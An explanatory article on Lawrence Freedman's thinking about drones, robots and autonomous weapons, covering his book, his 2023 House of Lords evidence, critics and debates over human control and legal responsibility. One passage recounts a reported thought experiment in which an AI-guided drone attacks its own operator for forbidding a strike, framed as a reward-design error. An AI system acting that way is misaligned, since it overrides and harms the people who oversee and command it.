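# Lawrence Freedman on drones, robots and autonomous weapons in "The Future of War"

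## What is "The Future of War" about, and where do robots and drones come in?

*The Future of War: A History* (2017) is British strategist Sir Lawrence Freedman's book about how people have imagined coming wars since the mid-nineteenth century, and why the wars that came were usually different. One of its later chapters, "Robots and Drones", covers remotely piloted aircraft and weapons that might choose their own targets. Freedman returned to the subject on 11 May 2023, when he gave evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. The transcript, the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), covers events after the book's publication, above all the war in Ukraine.

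Freedman is emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London. The defence scholar Kori Schake writes in *Book Review Roundtable* that he built the War Studies department there and wrote the official British history of the Falklands War. He also sat on the Chilcot inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the Iraq War.

### A history of forecasts

Freedman's book is about earlier attempts to predict the future of war. In a talk in New York, which appears as the Carnegie Council's *The Future of War* (2017), he explained that he had agreed to write about the future of war itself and had planned only an opening chapter on these attempts. But he found a mass of them, mostly wrong, and could see no reason why he should do better.

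Freedman was most struck by the purpose of this literature. Its writers, he told the audience, "were not making predictions, they were making prescriptions". They described a dreadful war so that readers would act to prevent it or prepare for it, whether by paying for a bigger army, settling a dispute or abolishing a class of weapon. His opening example is *The Battle of Dorking*, an 1871 pamphlet in which a German army crosses the Channel and defeats the British near a quiet town in southern England. The invasion plan was far-fetched, but the author's point was that the British army was not ready. H. G. Wells coined the term "atomic bombs" in a novel he wrote shortly before the First World War, in which he argued that only world government could end war. Freedman sees the same formula in the work of the American political scientist Graham Allison. In 2004 Allison called nuclear terrorism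 almost inevitable within a decade unless governments took the steps he listed, and in 2017 he wrote about war between the United States and China in much the same way.

In an interview in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Future of War*, Freedman calls such predictions "strategic", meaning that their authors wanted to influence decisions in the present. This makes the record hard to judge. A warning that governments heed will later look like a false prediction, and a writer who exaggerates to win an argument reveals little about how well a disinterested forecaster might have done. So the poor record does not by itself prove that forecasting must fail. Freedman (2017) argues for that separately in the introduction to *The Future of War*, on the grounds that the future depends on choices that people, including one's own government, have not yet made, in circumstances that nobody can be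 sure of.

Freedman adds that hardware is easier to anticipate than politics, because people usually have some idea of what engineers are developing. His British publisher advertises the book with the example of a 1912 story by Arthur Conan Doyle in which submarines sink passenger ships. Admirals accepted that submarines could do this, but dismissed the story because they thought no civilised nation would. The American Interest's *The Future of War* (2017), a review of the book, opens with a forecast that was only partly right, a fictional war from an 1892 magazine. It starts with an attempt on the life of a Prince Ferdinand in the Balkans, much as the real war did in 1914, but puts Britain and Germany on the same side.

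Reviewers admired the history but wanted more from it. The American Interest complained that Freedman describes the problems of forecasting without really analysing them, and that his closing advice, to take many forecasts seriously but treat them all "sceptically", gives policymakers little new help. Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, two Pentagon technology scouts who contributed to the roundtable that Schake introduced, objected that Freedman looks almost entirely at Britain and the United States. He acknowledges this, explaining that he knows these countries best and that their long period as leading powers made them worry about more threats than most. The narrow focus limits the book's treatment of drones, because by 2017 the United States was no longer the only country whose ideas about them mattered.

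### The place of chapter 22

The book has twenty-five chapters in three parts. Part One runs from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the Cold War and focuses on an ideal of war in which regular armies settle a dispute in one battle. Part Two covers the years after 1990, when Western governments and scholars turned to civil wars, intervention and terrorism and found little theory to guide them. Part Three continues to the time of writing. It begins with "Hybrid Wars" and "Cyberwar", followed by chapter 22, "Robots and Drones", then "Mega-Cities and Climate Change" and two concluding chapters on future wars and forecasting.

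Chapter 22 starts on page 239 of the American (PublicAffairs) edition and, at about fifteen pages, is the longest chapter in Part Three. Part Three is the shortest of the book's three parts, covering cyberwar, climate change, drones and gang violence in some 62 pages, according to *The Future of War* in the Yale Review of International Studies. The book is not a survey of military robotics. The Economist's *Optimism has made wars likelier and bloodier* says in its first line that this is "not really a book about the future of warfare", if that means exotic technology.

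Robots matter to Freedman because they fit an older ideal of classical warfare. He writes in the introduction that advances in robotics and AI offered "sleek and almost dehumanised versions" of it, with machines in place of disciplined regiments and, often, the same hope of a decisive first blow. He contrasts this with the civil wars then being fought, which were grim and slow and drew in outsiders who were as likely to prolong them as to end them.

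The chapter's epigraph is the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in his 1942 story "Runaround". The Glittering Eye's *The Three Laws* gives the wording. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two.

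Asimov's laws don't work as rules for a weapon. Most weapons exist to injure people or to threaten them with injury, and because the First Law outranks the Second, a robot that followed both would refuse an order to shoot a person. The clause about inaction would even oblige it to shield enemy soldiers from its own side. *The Third Offset Must Update Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an article in The National Interest, proposes replacing the word "human" with "friend" and keeping a person in control of firing. This would make the weapon usable but remove most of the protection. The revised laws would not protect a farmer in his field, who is neither friend nor foe, or an enemy who has surrendered, though international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, protects both. The article raises the problem of neutral parties but sets it aside as too complex. Asimov also addressed his laws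 to the robot, whereas the law of war places its duties on states and on the people who fight.

### Remote, automated, autonomous

"Drone" is the everyday word for any uncrewed aircraft, and by extension for uncrewed boats and vehicles. It applies however much the machine does on its own, so a reader can't tell from the word alone who decides to fire.

A person at a distance flies a remotely piloted aircraft and decides when it fires. The American Predator and Reaper are familiar examples. They can hover over hostile territory for hours, watching, and then launch a guided missile "at remote command", as Encounter Books' *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives* puts it.

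An automated weapon follows a set routine when its sensors detect a particular kind of event. Freedman's example for the Lords was Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against rockets and missiles. It calculates where each incoming missile will land, ignores those that will do no harm, ranks the rest and assigns something to stop them, all within seconds. He compared it with the control rooms of the Battle of Britain in 1940, where people did the same job by moving markers on a table.

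An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In 2014 Russia's Strategic Missile Forces posted robots, each with several sensors and a heavy machine gun, at five ballistic missile sites. Future for Advanced Research and Studies' *Military Robots* quotes a Russian statement that they could find and destroy targets "without human involvement". This is the Russian military's own account of what the robots could do, and it doesn't show whether they were allowed to do it.

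The line between automated and autonomous weapons is not sharp. Read literally, the definition of an autonomous weapon also covers Iron Dome, as well as Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, whenever the crew sets it to automatic. These differ from the weapons that worry people because their task is narrow, and a fast object heading for a ship at sea is hard to mistake for a civilian. The Lords committee addressed this difficulty in its final report, after written evidence had warned that a narrow definition would soon go out of date. According to the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, the committee replied that autonomy lies on a spectrum and that a weapon can be autonomous in only some of its functions, and it urged the government to define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons separately.

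A second set of terms describes the person's place in the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces who sat on the committee, summarised this cycle as "inform, decide, act" and pointed out that AI could be used at every step.

| Position of the person | What it means | A real system |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person must approve each attack | The robots that South Korea put on patrol along its northern border in 2014, which cannot fire without a human |
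| On the loop | A person can only supervise and stop the weapon | Phalanx in automatic mode, with a sailor able to switch it off |
| Out of the loop | A person has no part in the attack | The Russian sentry robots, if they work as Russia described |

Human supervision, the middle row, can be weaker than it looks. Freedman told the committee that Iron Dome leaves "no room for human intervention", because a person would decide too late. A supervisor with two seconds to react may have a formal veto but no real part in the attack. This time pressure complicates any demand for human control, including Freedman's.

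### Drones and forecasts in 2017

When the book came out, the armed drones in the news were remotely piloted aircraft, usually American. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (2016) revisited political analyst Peter Singer's 2009 book *Wired for War* to see what had changed. The United States had greatly increased its use of drones for targeted killing, China and European countries were trying to match American aircraft, and several programmes were working on swarms, groups of small drones that coordinate with one another. In one American test, three fighter jets released 103 Perdix micro-drones from their flare dispensers. The Cipher Brief's *swarming the battlefield combat evolves toward lethal autonomous weapons* described Perdix as only semi-autonomous and concluded that the technology had not yet produced weapons beyond meaningful human control.

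Forecasts went much further than this. The Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy sought an advantage over rivals of nearly equal strength through AI and autonomous systems. Enthusiasts, as The Economist summarised them, expected machines to do most of the fighting and make decisions faster than any person could. Hurst Publishers' *The Coming of 'Killer Robots'* recalls two earlier studies. One predicted that robots would run and walk on the battlefield by 2020, and the other, from 2003, predicted that autonomous robots would be fully integrated into combat by 2025. *The Coming of 'Killer Robots'* called progress in robotics "painfully slow". In 2018 The Strategy Bridge asked Freedman what would become of classical warfare in an age of autonomous systems. He answered "I just don't know", and added that most wars were still crude affairs, fought with whatever firepower people had to hand.

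### The Lords evidence of May 2023

The House of Lords set up its committee on AI in weapon systems on 31 January 2023. Computer Weekly's *Lords AI weapons committee holds first evidence session* reported that the committee would examine the ethics of developing and using autonomous weapons, their reliability and the danger that they might escalate a conflict. Its chairman was Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons who belonged to no party, according to Drone Wars UK's *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023). Freedman was the only witness at the fifth public session. He was to give evidence on "the realities of how artificial intelligence will affect warfare" and on how policy could keep up, according to the UK Parliament's notice for the session, *AI in weapon systems* (2023).

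Lisvane began with Freedman's published line about technology encouraging the fantasy of a fast, easy and decisive war, and asked whether it still held now that machines were improving so quickly. The session started from the book's argument, but its examples came largely from Ukraine, where the full-scale war was then in its fifteenth month. Freedman called that war "the best evidence we have" but said he was wary of drawing lessons from it before it was over.

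Freedman was open about the limits of his knowledge. He said he did not know enough to give a definitive answer on whether Britain was leading or obstructing the international talks, and that he was not enough of a technologist to judge the future supply of chips and computing power. A month later, on 17 June, he wrote "I claim no specialist expertise on the technology" in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, an essay for the newsletter *Comment is Freed* (Freedman, 2023). He added that he could not explain what was happening in AI or where it would lead, but he offered a way to think about its military effects that started from "the character of warfare as a violent duel". His remarks on how an enemy will respond to a new weapon therefore deserve more weight than his remarks on what the weapon will be able to do.

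## Why does Freedman doubt that drones and robots will transform war?

Freedman expects armed forces to use drones, robots and AI, but he doubts that these machines will let one side win quickly or that they will change war as a whole. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, we may learn from technology how people will fight a future war, but not who will fight it, when, where or why. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), writing on drones and international security, report that some other scholars foresee an "unmanned revolution in military affairs", which would alter the organisation of armed forces and the stability of whole regions.

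Reviewers said little about chapter 22. Neiberg (2018), in *Predicting War*, reads Freedman as looking for answers more in ideas than in machines. On this reading, armed forces need sound concepts for using new weapons and some notion of how their enemies will use them. Neither Neiberg nor the critics in the roundtable that Schake introduced go through the chapter's examples of particular drones, robots or swarms. Freedman's general reasons appear in the book's introduction and conclusion, where they cover every new weapon since the mid-nineteenth century. He applied them to drones mainly in his evidence to the Lords.

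### The hope of a quick victory

In his introduction, Freedman describes a recurring search for a "knockout blow" that would end a war almost as soon as it began. Writers on future war gave far less thought to what would happen if the enemy recovered and kept fighting.

He traced this idea through 150 years in the Carnegie Council talk. The Prussians defeated the French at Sedan in a single day in September 1870, and Emperor Napoleon III surrendered, but the French deposed him and fought on. German commanders still believed that one battle could settle a war, and in August 1914 they tried again to win that way and failed. In 1941 Germany surprised the Soviet Union, and Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor. Both attacks went well at first, but the attackers ended in complete defeat. The victims mainly learned to fear another surprise, though people might have been expected to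 conclude that a surprise attack on a stronger country is foolish. American strategists spent the 1950s debating a "nuclear Pearl Harbor", and their successors worried about an electronic one.

New technology keeps alive the hope of quick victory because it gives planners a reason to think that the next first blow will succeed where earlier ones failed. Freedman's list of inventions that unsettled ideas about battle runs from machine guns and submarines to precision guidance and AI. The book's conclusion describes the fantasy of a fast, easy and decisive war, which Lord Lisvane raised with Freedman in 2023. In a passage that the lawyer Michael Karnavas quotes at length in *Book Review*, Freedman contrasts this fantasy with the slow and indecisive wars in which Western forces kept finding themselves. The American general H. R. McMaster called the belief that technology will bring quick victories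 the "vampire fallacy" because it is so hard to kill, and robots are an obvious next technology to attract that belief.

Japan did win the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 after opening it with a surprise attack on the Russian fleet, and Neiberg points out that Freedman pays this war little attention. But the war lasted a year and a half, so the attack helped Japan without deciding the outcome. It also set a bad example. Mike Gallagher, a contributor to the roundtable, says Freedman shows that Japan's military leaders in 1941 believed they could repeat such successes against the United States.

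### Weapon and countermeasure

A new weapon seldom gives one side an advantage for long. Freedman writes in the conclusion that the technology was "rarely monopolized", and that when one side did lead, its adversaries found ways to limit the effects.

In 2023 Freedman gave the Lords committee a fuller account of why this happens. He objected to "technological determinism", the belief that changes in technology determine how war changes. He said war is a duel between two sides that "resist and find ways to adapt". People who talk about an AI arms race usually imagine both sides trying to build the same thing, but because each side adapts, an arms race can also mean one side working to neutralise what the other already has. Freedman called this the most important kind and said that it goes on daily.

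He gave the example of cyberwarfare. Many people expected Russia to open its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 with a crippling attack on computer networks. Russia did try, Freedman said, but the attack failed because people knew what was coming and had taken precautions.

Freedman told the committee that American drones could loiter over targets in the "war on terror" after 2001 partly because "nobody was shooting back at them". This advantage depended on the enemy as well as the aircraft, so a country that builds a similar drone may not have the same advantage against an enemy that can shoot it down.

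A loitering drone has to stay over the same area for a long time, and a slow aircraft that does so is an easy target for anyone with radar and suitable missiles. It also has to send pictures to its operator and receive instructions over a radio link, which an enemy with the right equipment can jam. Al-Qaeda and the Taliban had little means of shooting drones down or jamming their links, but against a state with working air defences, the same drone might not survive long enough to find its target. The United States therefore could not count on having this advantage in a different war.

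Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann reached a similar conclusion in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* in 2016, when almost a dozen states had armed drones. They argued that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" in wars between states because air defences could shoot them down. They expected states to keep using drones against terrorists and domestic opponents, who usually lack such defences.

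By May 2023 Freedman could see the second kind of arms race under way in Ukraine. Jamming had made some of the more sophisticated drones less useful, among them the Turkish ones that had drawn attention early in the war. Soldiers were adapting cheap commercial drones instead, many of them from China. They could afford to lose a lot of these, and it was a good bargain if the enemy spent an air defence missile on one. (*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023.)

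Drones therefore stayed on the battlefield, but countermeasures changed which ones were worth having. Freedman told the committee that drones were becoming more important even as they became cheaper and less sophisticated. His doubt that drones will transform war is compatible with a weapon spreading everywhere and mattering a great deal, provided that both sides have it and keep adjusting to each other.

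He took much the same view of swarms. He found it "perfectly plausible" that armies would send them against enemy systems, but called this a new way of doing what armed forces have always done. By his reasoning, the enemy would then attack the swarm's weak points, and the links between the drones are an obvious one.

### New methods on top of old ones

Freedman also told the Lords that war is "layered", with new methods added to older ones that normally still make up most of the activity. In videos from Ukraine he had seen troops fighting almost hand to hand in trenches, in scenes that would have been familiar in the First World War. Other videos showed soldiers in the same war, at the same time, using iPads and the Starlink satellite network to receive intelligence and direct artillery accurately onto targets.

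Freedman's doubts are partly about supply. People have associated modern warfare with smart weapons for more than thirty years, but an army can run out of them very quickly. Freedman said Russia had used up much of its stock and had gone back to artillery barrages and "rather hopeless infantry assaults". Britain had given so much to Ukraine that its own stocks were nearly empty. An infantry company may know far more about its surroundings than it once did, but that is little help if the guns behind it have no shells. He wanted defence planners to look for the specific areas where AI could make a real difference and to keep the older layers of technology in working order.

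Layering shows that new technology does not replace everything else, but the new layer may still be important. If a shell hits its target because of a satellite picture, the picture may matter more than its small share of the effort suggests. Freedman allowed for this, saying that the various parts could have more impact when armed forces join them in a wider network. He also pointed out that the Americans, with their air power, would have fought the war in Ukraine very differently.

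### The wars that forecasters leave out

Freedman's last reason, given in the Carnegie Council talk, is that most writing on the subject describes "proper fights" between regular armies, now with drones or robots added, while actual war "is vicious, and it is nasty, and it kills the wrong people". His best prediction was that future wars would resemble recent ones, meaning civil wars that never quite end, in societies already in poor condition. The book's introduction reports forty armed conflicts in 2014, up from thirty-four the year before and the most since 1999.

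Better weapons do little about the causes of such wars. Militias, terrorist groups and criminal gangs overlap, and some of the people involved come to make their living from the fighting, so they have a reason to keep it going. Accurate weapons can help a force avoid civilians, but they can also help it target them, as Freedman said the Russian air campaign in Syria had shown. In Afghanistan, the United States could fly drones over an enemy that had almost no way to shoot them down. *Ghost in the Machine* still describes two decades of war there as exposing the limits of American technological dominance.

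However, the number of civil wars is a poor guide to how much other wars matter. Armed forces prepare for war between major powers because losing one could be catastrophic, even if such wars are rare. Freedman corrects a picture of war in general, but his point is little help in predicting what robots might do in a war between China and the United States. Also, most of his evidence in 2023 came from a large war between two regular armies.

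### The critics of 2018

Schake's roundtable appeared in the *Texas National Security Review* on 7 August 2018. Freedman had replied to other reviewers that May, in a roundtable of the scholarly network H-Diplo, so that reply cannot be a response to these critics. But his book and later statements contain points that could be used to answer them.

Brown and Singh disagree with him most directly. They argue that the first blows in Freedman's examples failed because the attackers lacked superior technology. Where one side did have it, they write, "there was decisive victory". Their main example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the United States defeated what they describe as the world's sixth largest army within days and with few casualties. They credit the victory to satellite navigation and communications, night vision and laser-guided munitions.

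Freedman does not deny that technology can bring a quick victory, as it did in the 1991 Gulf War. He told the Lords that one side does simply impose its will "on occasion", and he recalled what an impression that war's precision weapons had made. But conditions also favoured the Americans, who were fighting in open desert, where an army is hard to hide, and had the limited aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait. In 2003 they again had much better technology and beat the Iraqi army quickly. However, according to Freedman, who had studied that war for the Chilcot inquiry, the invading force was half the size needed to control the population afterwards. Gallagher, who served in Iraq as a Marine, cites the book's point that three American presidents each announced the end of combat there too early.

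Brown and Singh say the United States did not win in Korea and Vietnam, despite having better weapons, because its leaders were unwilling to use everything they had. This explanation weakens Brown and Singh's rule, because governments nearly always limit the force they use, and for the United States "everything" would have included nuclear weapons. A rule that works only when leaders ignore such limits is of little use for understanding the wars they are likely to fight.

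Brown and Singh are more convincing when they ask Freedman to treat great-power wars separately from civil wars and insurgencies, because superior weapons may well count for more when two regular armies meet. But in a war between great powers it may not be clear who has the superior weapons. Brown and Singh themselves ask whether the United States still has a decisive lead. They also give an example of the race between weapon and countermeasure that Freedman has in mind. They describe China turning to cheaper technologies, such as drone swarms and hypersonic missiles, to counter American strengths, which include aircraft carriers too expensive to replace.

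Their complaint that he neglects economic strength is also relevant to drones, since an army that loses thousands needs factories or suppliers to replace them. But Freedman disagrees with them less than the complaint suggests, because in his introduction he names economic strength among the things that increasingly decide a war once the first blow has failed.

Heather Roff, a researcher who had worked as an ethicist at the AI company DeepMind, objects that the book says too little about Korea and Vietnam, the latter of which matters particularly for the history of robots. From 1961 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran a counterinsurgency research programme for south-east Asia that included surveillance and target acquisition. It also developed sensors to place in the jungle. In 1970 General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, described a future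 battlefield on which data links, computers and automated fire control would find and target the enemy almost instantly. He was confident that Americans would applaud developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". Roff sees the same vision in the Gulf War and in the Third Offset strategy. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second most senior official, said that Americans should be ashamed if, in ten years' time, the first through a breach was not a robot.

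Roff has found a real gap in the history, but the evidence she adds supports Freedman's argument. By 1968 the United States had advanced technology and more than 536,000 troops in Vietnam, and it still could not win. Two decades later, weapons from the same line of development worked very well against Iraq. The comparison is imperfect because the technology had improved a great deal in the meantime. But the enemy, the terrain and the aim of the war had also changed, so an explanation based only on the weapons is incomplete.

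Gallagher, then a Republican member of the House Armed Services Committee, wanted to know why forecasts fail. He found three brief reasons on the book's second-to-last page: people bend predictions to suit the policies they favour, bureaucracies discourage thinking about unwelcome possibilities, and organisations project the recent past into the future. He thought Freedman could have said much more, for example about pressure to agree within groups, bad relations between political and military leaders, and the shortage of regional experts in the American government.

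This criticism is fair. A defence planner who reads Freedman will learn to distrust promises of a quick victory, but will not learn how to tell which new weapons will matter. Freedman has never claimed to offer such a method, and he told The Strategy Bridge that he was "a bit loath to lecture policy-makers". He did add to his explanation in that interview, saying that some issues get attention because they fit a particular service's core mission, and that armed forces organise their training so closely around one set of expectations that changing course is disruptive. His most practical advice came five years later, when he told the Lords to watch what others would do to interfere with drones as well as how Britain used its own.

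## Who should decide to kill, and who answers for it?

Reviewers of *The Future of War* report very little from chapter 22 about human control of robots or legal responsibility for the robots' actions. The Spectator's *Ratings war* (2017) mentions Freedman's point that an enemy might hack drones, but its remarks on the ethics of targeted killing are the reviewer's own. Tim Schultz of the US Naval War College, who reviewed the book for The Strategy Bridge, wanted more on how moral standards shift as weapons change. He pointed out that few people in the 1930s would have foreseen how widely the public would accept the firebombing of cities in the 1940s. Freedman's views on control and responsibility are clearer in what he said after the book came out.

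### The lawyers behind the drone operator

After Freedman's Carnegie Council talk in October 2017, a student asked what role ethics has when a state fights a group that does not observe the law. Freedman answered that insurgents know Western forces will hold back if civilians are close by. "There are lawyers sitting behind the drone operator", he said, telling the operator what not to hit, while the insurgents attack civilians without compunction. He agreed that this was unfair in a way. But Western governments had often intervened to protect people or steady a failing state, and he thought they would struggle to explain why they should be free to kill civilians there.

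A remotely piloted aircraft gives time for this kind of legal advice because its crew is in no danger and can usually wait. Distance does not seem to make killing easy for the crew. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, cites research showing that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress at similar rates to pilots in the cockpit. An autonomous weapon is harder to supervise because a lawyer can advise on whether to launch it, but not on each target.

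### Defence, attack and narrow problems

By May 2023 Freedman had a more definite position. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that machines can take defensive decisions when people would be too slow, as Iron Dome does. He said a decision to attack is different because the commander is taking the initiative, so "you absolutely have to keep humans in the loop". He did not want anyone to take such bold decisions on the basis of a computer's output, "however good the algorithms".

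Lord Houghton had argued that a commander can never hand legal or moral responsibility to a machine, but can allow it to act automatically for a time, provided that testing has shown what it might destroy and the commander understands this. Freedman agreed, but warned that in war systems break down and weapons land in the wrong place. His general rule was that AI does best with a narrow problem and a lot of information, and is more likely to mislead as the question gets wider and the data less reliable. He thought people might trust a driverless car on a motorway but not in the middle of London, where too many different things can happen. Air defence is more like motorway driving because the problem is narrower.

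Freedman did want computers to help people choose targets. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO governments argued at length over what to bomb. Some of the arguments were political, while others depended on recent intelligence or on international humanitarian law. He said AI could quickly assemble the relevant material and leave the decision to people.

Freedman worried about answers that nobody can explain. When an older computer system gave a bad answer, its users could usually trace it to bad data. With newer systems, they may not know how much weight the software gave each factor. Freedman compared this with an official who relies on a computer to decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit, without knowing how well it has applied the rules. The software might also ignore an odd piece of data that would have made a person curious. An officer who relies on such software may approve every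 attack and still have little control over any of them. Unlike Iron Dome's operators, this officer has time to judge the advice but no way to check it. Freedman's demand for a human in the loop therefore achieves little unless that person understands the system well enough to reject its answer.

### The officer who guessed right

Freedman illustrated the problem of time with a case from the 1991 Gulf War. An officer on a Royal Navy ship, HMS Gloucester, had moments to decide whether a radar object heading for an American ship was a missile or an airliner. He risked the lives of American sailors if he waited and of everyone on an airliner if he fired. He correctly decided that it was a missile, but nobody could work out how he had known until investigators went back to the radar record and saw that the trace began at the shore. An aircraft that had come from some distance would not have first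 appeared there.

Freedman used this story to argue that new technology could do the same job as intuition, because the clue was in the data all along. People usually tell it to show the value of intuition. His argument is plausible, but people recognised the clue only afterwards, so nobody could have written it into a program. A system that learned from many radar tracks might have found it. Someone would still have to know where it was safe to rely on the clue, because an airliner taking off from a coastal airport also first appears near the shore.

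The person in that story got it right, but people in the loop can also get it wrong. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

### Are a robot's mistakes new?

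Freedman told the committee that the problems people fear from autonomous weapons are not "different in kind" from those of earlier wars. He called the main fear "The Terminator" problem, in which a robot decides that the people it should defend are the enemy. Soldiers already fire on their own side when they feel threatened and have poor information. He thought AI might sometimes lead to better decisions and less damage. He also thought the possibility of illegal use was a reason to think hard about how a weapon is used, but did not justify refusing to develop it.

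A few weeks later, a story appeared that seemed to describe this fear. As Freedman recounts in his June 2023 essay, an AI-guided drone in a simulation had reportedly been ordered to destroy an enemy air defence system and attacked anything that interfered, including the operator who told it not to strike. Some people thought a real operator had died. It then emerged that even the simulation had not happened and the story described only a "thought experiment".

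The story is therefore not evidence of how a drone behaves. It does describe an understandable design error, in which a machine is rewarded for destroying the target but not penalized for disobeying. Engineers would need to test for that error, which is easier when the task is narrow.

Freedman's comparison with old accidents works better for one mistake than for many. A frightened soldier misjudges one situation, while a software fault may be present in every copy of a weapon and make them all fail on the same day. Horowitz also warns that the algorithms of several countries might react to one another unpredictably. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-speed trading programs sent the American stock market into a sudden fall. Freedman acknowledged part of this problem when he told the committee that mistakes can have larger consequences because people trust a system to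 work.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known philosophical objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by one. Robert Sparrow made this argument in 2007. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (Müller 2016) sets it out carefully before rejecting it.

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills surrendering soldiers. The commander may say that he had orders to use the weapon and could not have predicted what it would do. Its designers built what they were asked to build, a machine that chooses its own targets. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it has no desires to reflect on or resist and does not understand what it has done. But a just war requires that someone can answer for such a killing. If nobody can, the argument goes, armed forces should not use the weapon.

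This argument helped build support for a ban. A University of Birmingham commission recommended one in 2014, partly because it was unclear who would be responsible for a robot's unlawful acts. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, also wants a ban, and in 2015 Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed a call for one. Some opponents add that a machine should never decide who lives and who dies, even if it makes no mistakes. Müller quotes this objection but does not reply to it separately.

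Müller accepts that there will sometimes be a responsibility gap but denies that this is a reason for a ban. His example is a bridge over a river that is usually two metres deep and has not exceeded five metres in 200 years. A flood raises the river to eight metres and the bridge collapses. If the engineers and inspectors took proper care, nobody is to blame, and we do not stop building bridges. He wants the same approach to weapons. Governments would set technical standards, and making or distributing a weapon that fell short of them would be a war crime. A soldier who used a sound weapon in conditions it was not designed for would be responsible for the result. If everyone had taken due care, the deaths would be an accident.

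Müller adds that robots can record everything they do, which would make it easier to find out what happened than in most battles today. He concludes that robots would narrow the gap.

The bridge is a good answer to the claim that there must never be a death without a culprit, but it is a poor model of war because an enemy, unlike a river, will try to create the conditions for which a weapon was not designed. Freedman's picture of war as a duel suggests that such failures may be much more common than floods, and Müller himself would rule out a weapon that frequently left nobody responsible. His point about records also depends on armed forces handing over records that may incriminate them.

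Horowitz reports another answer, which is to treat the weapon as a tool and hold the commander responsible, much as commanders are for war crimes by their units. This may be unfair to a commander whose weapon malfunctions, but it would give commanders a strong reason to use autonomous weapons only when confident of the result.

### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could kill unlawfully less often than soldiers do, because they don't feel the rage, desire for revenge or exhaustion that leads soldiers to do it. Müller adds that robots do not rape and can risk letting the enemy fire first. He expects them to reduce the suffering of war overall, though he accepts that they may make war more likely in the short run.

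Opponents reply that a soldier can also show mercy. In Horowitz's example, a soldier might spare an enemy who is putting down his weapon or seems about to surrender, while a robot would follow its orders and kill him. Müller concedes that for some time it will be very difficult to build a machine that can tell whether an individual is a combatant, although recognising a tank or a submarine is much easier. So his case is strongest for the narrow problems that Freedman would also trust a machine to handle.

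Freedman's explanation of why soldiers commit crimes complicates Arkin's argument. He said in the Carnegie Council discussion that much of what went wrong in Iraq, including the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, happened because nobody had prepared soldiers for the situations they were in. British soldiers in Northern Ireland, by contrast, had carried cards listing what they could and could not do. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove anger as a cause of war crimes, but a machine also needs preparation and may fail in situations its designers did not expect.

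Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has moved towards Arkin's position. He chaired the Birmingham commission that recommended a ban in 2014, but writes in *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas, adapted from a talk in June 2026) that advances in AI have changed his mind. A soldier deciding whether to fire weighs the military gain against likely civilian deaths, and confidence in the intelligence against the risks of waiting. Omand thinks commanders could assign weights to these considerations in advance and train a machine to apply them. The machine would record its reasoning, and "the commander who set the weights" would answer for any error.

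Omand's proposal answers Freedman's worry about hidden weighting directly but only in part. It would make the commander's choices easier to examine, because a commander can state how many civilian deaths would be too many for a given target. That does not explain how the software identified the people in a courtyard as soldiers, which might remain as obscure as before. If the identification was wrong, the software may have applied the commander's weights perfectly and still killed the wrong people.

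### Rules short of a ban

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on policy at the Pentagon, takes a middle position in *Army of None* (2018). He accepts that machines able to kill on their own are within reach. Hoffman (2018), in *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are*, says Scharre prefers agreed principles on the role of human judgement to a ban, and complains that he examines the ethical dangers more rigorously than the military opportunities. In a warmer review for *Foreign Affairs*, Freedman praised Scharre for getting past the clichés about "killer robots" and for paying attention to human failings as well as to what machines can do.

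In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook also rejects both a ban and reliance on existing law alone. He argues that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful but differ so much from earlier weapons that states should require meaningful human control. Under this disputed standard, people must understand and direct an attack well enough to answer for it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross made a more specific proposal in 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons would be legal, with limits on their targets, on where and for how long they operate, and on their use near civilians. A person would also have to be able to intervene. The organisation's broad 2016 definition of these weapons, quoted in E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*,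 counts searching for, identifying and tracking a target as part of selecting it.

Freedman is more cautious about new law. He told the Lords committee that international law "tends to work best as broad principles" and that detailed lists of what is allowed soon cause problems. The software that directs a drone to look at a trench may differ little from the software that directs it to drop a grenade there. He wanted states to apply existing humanitarian law and doubted they could easily go much further. The Red Cross proposal partly avoids this problem because most of its limits concern how people use a weapon, regardless of its software.

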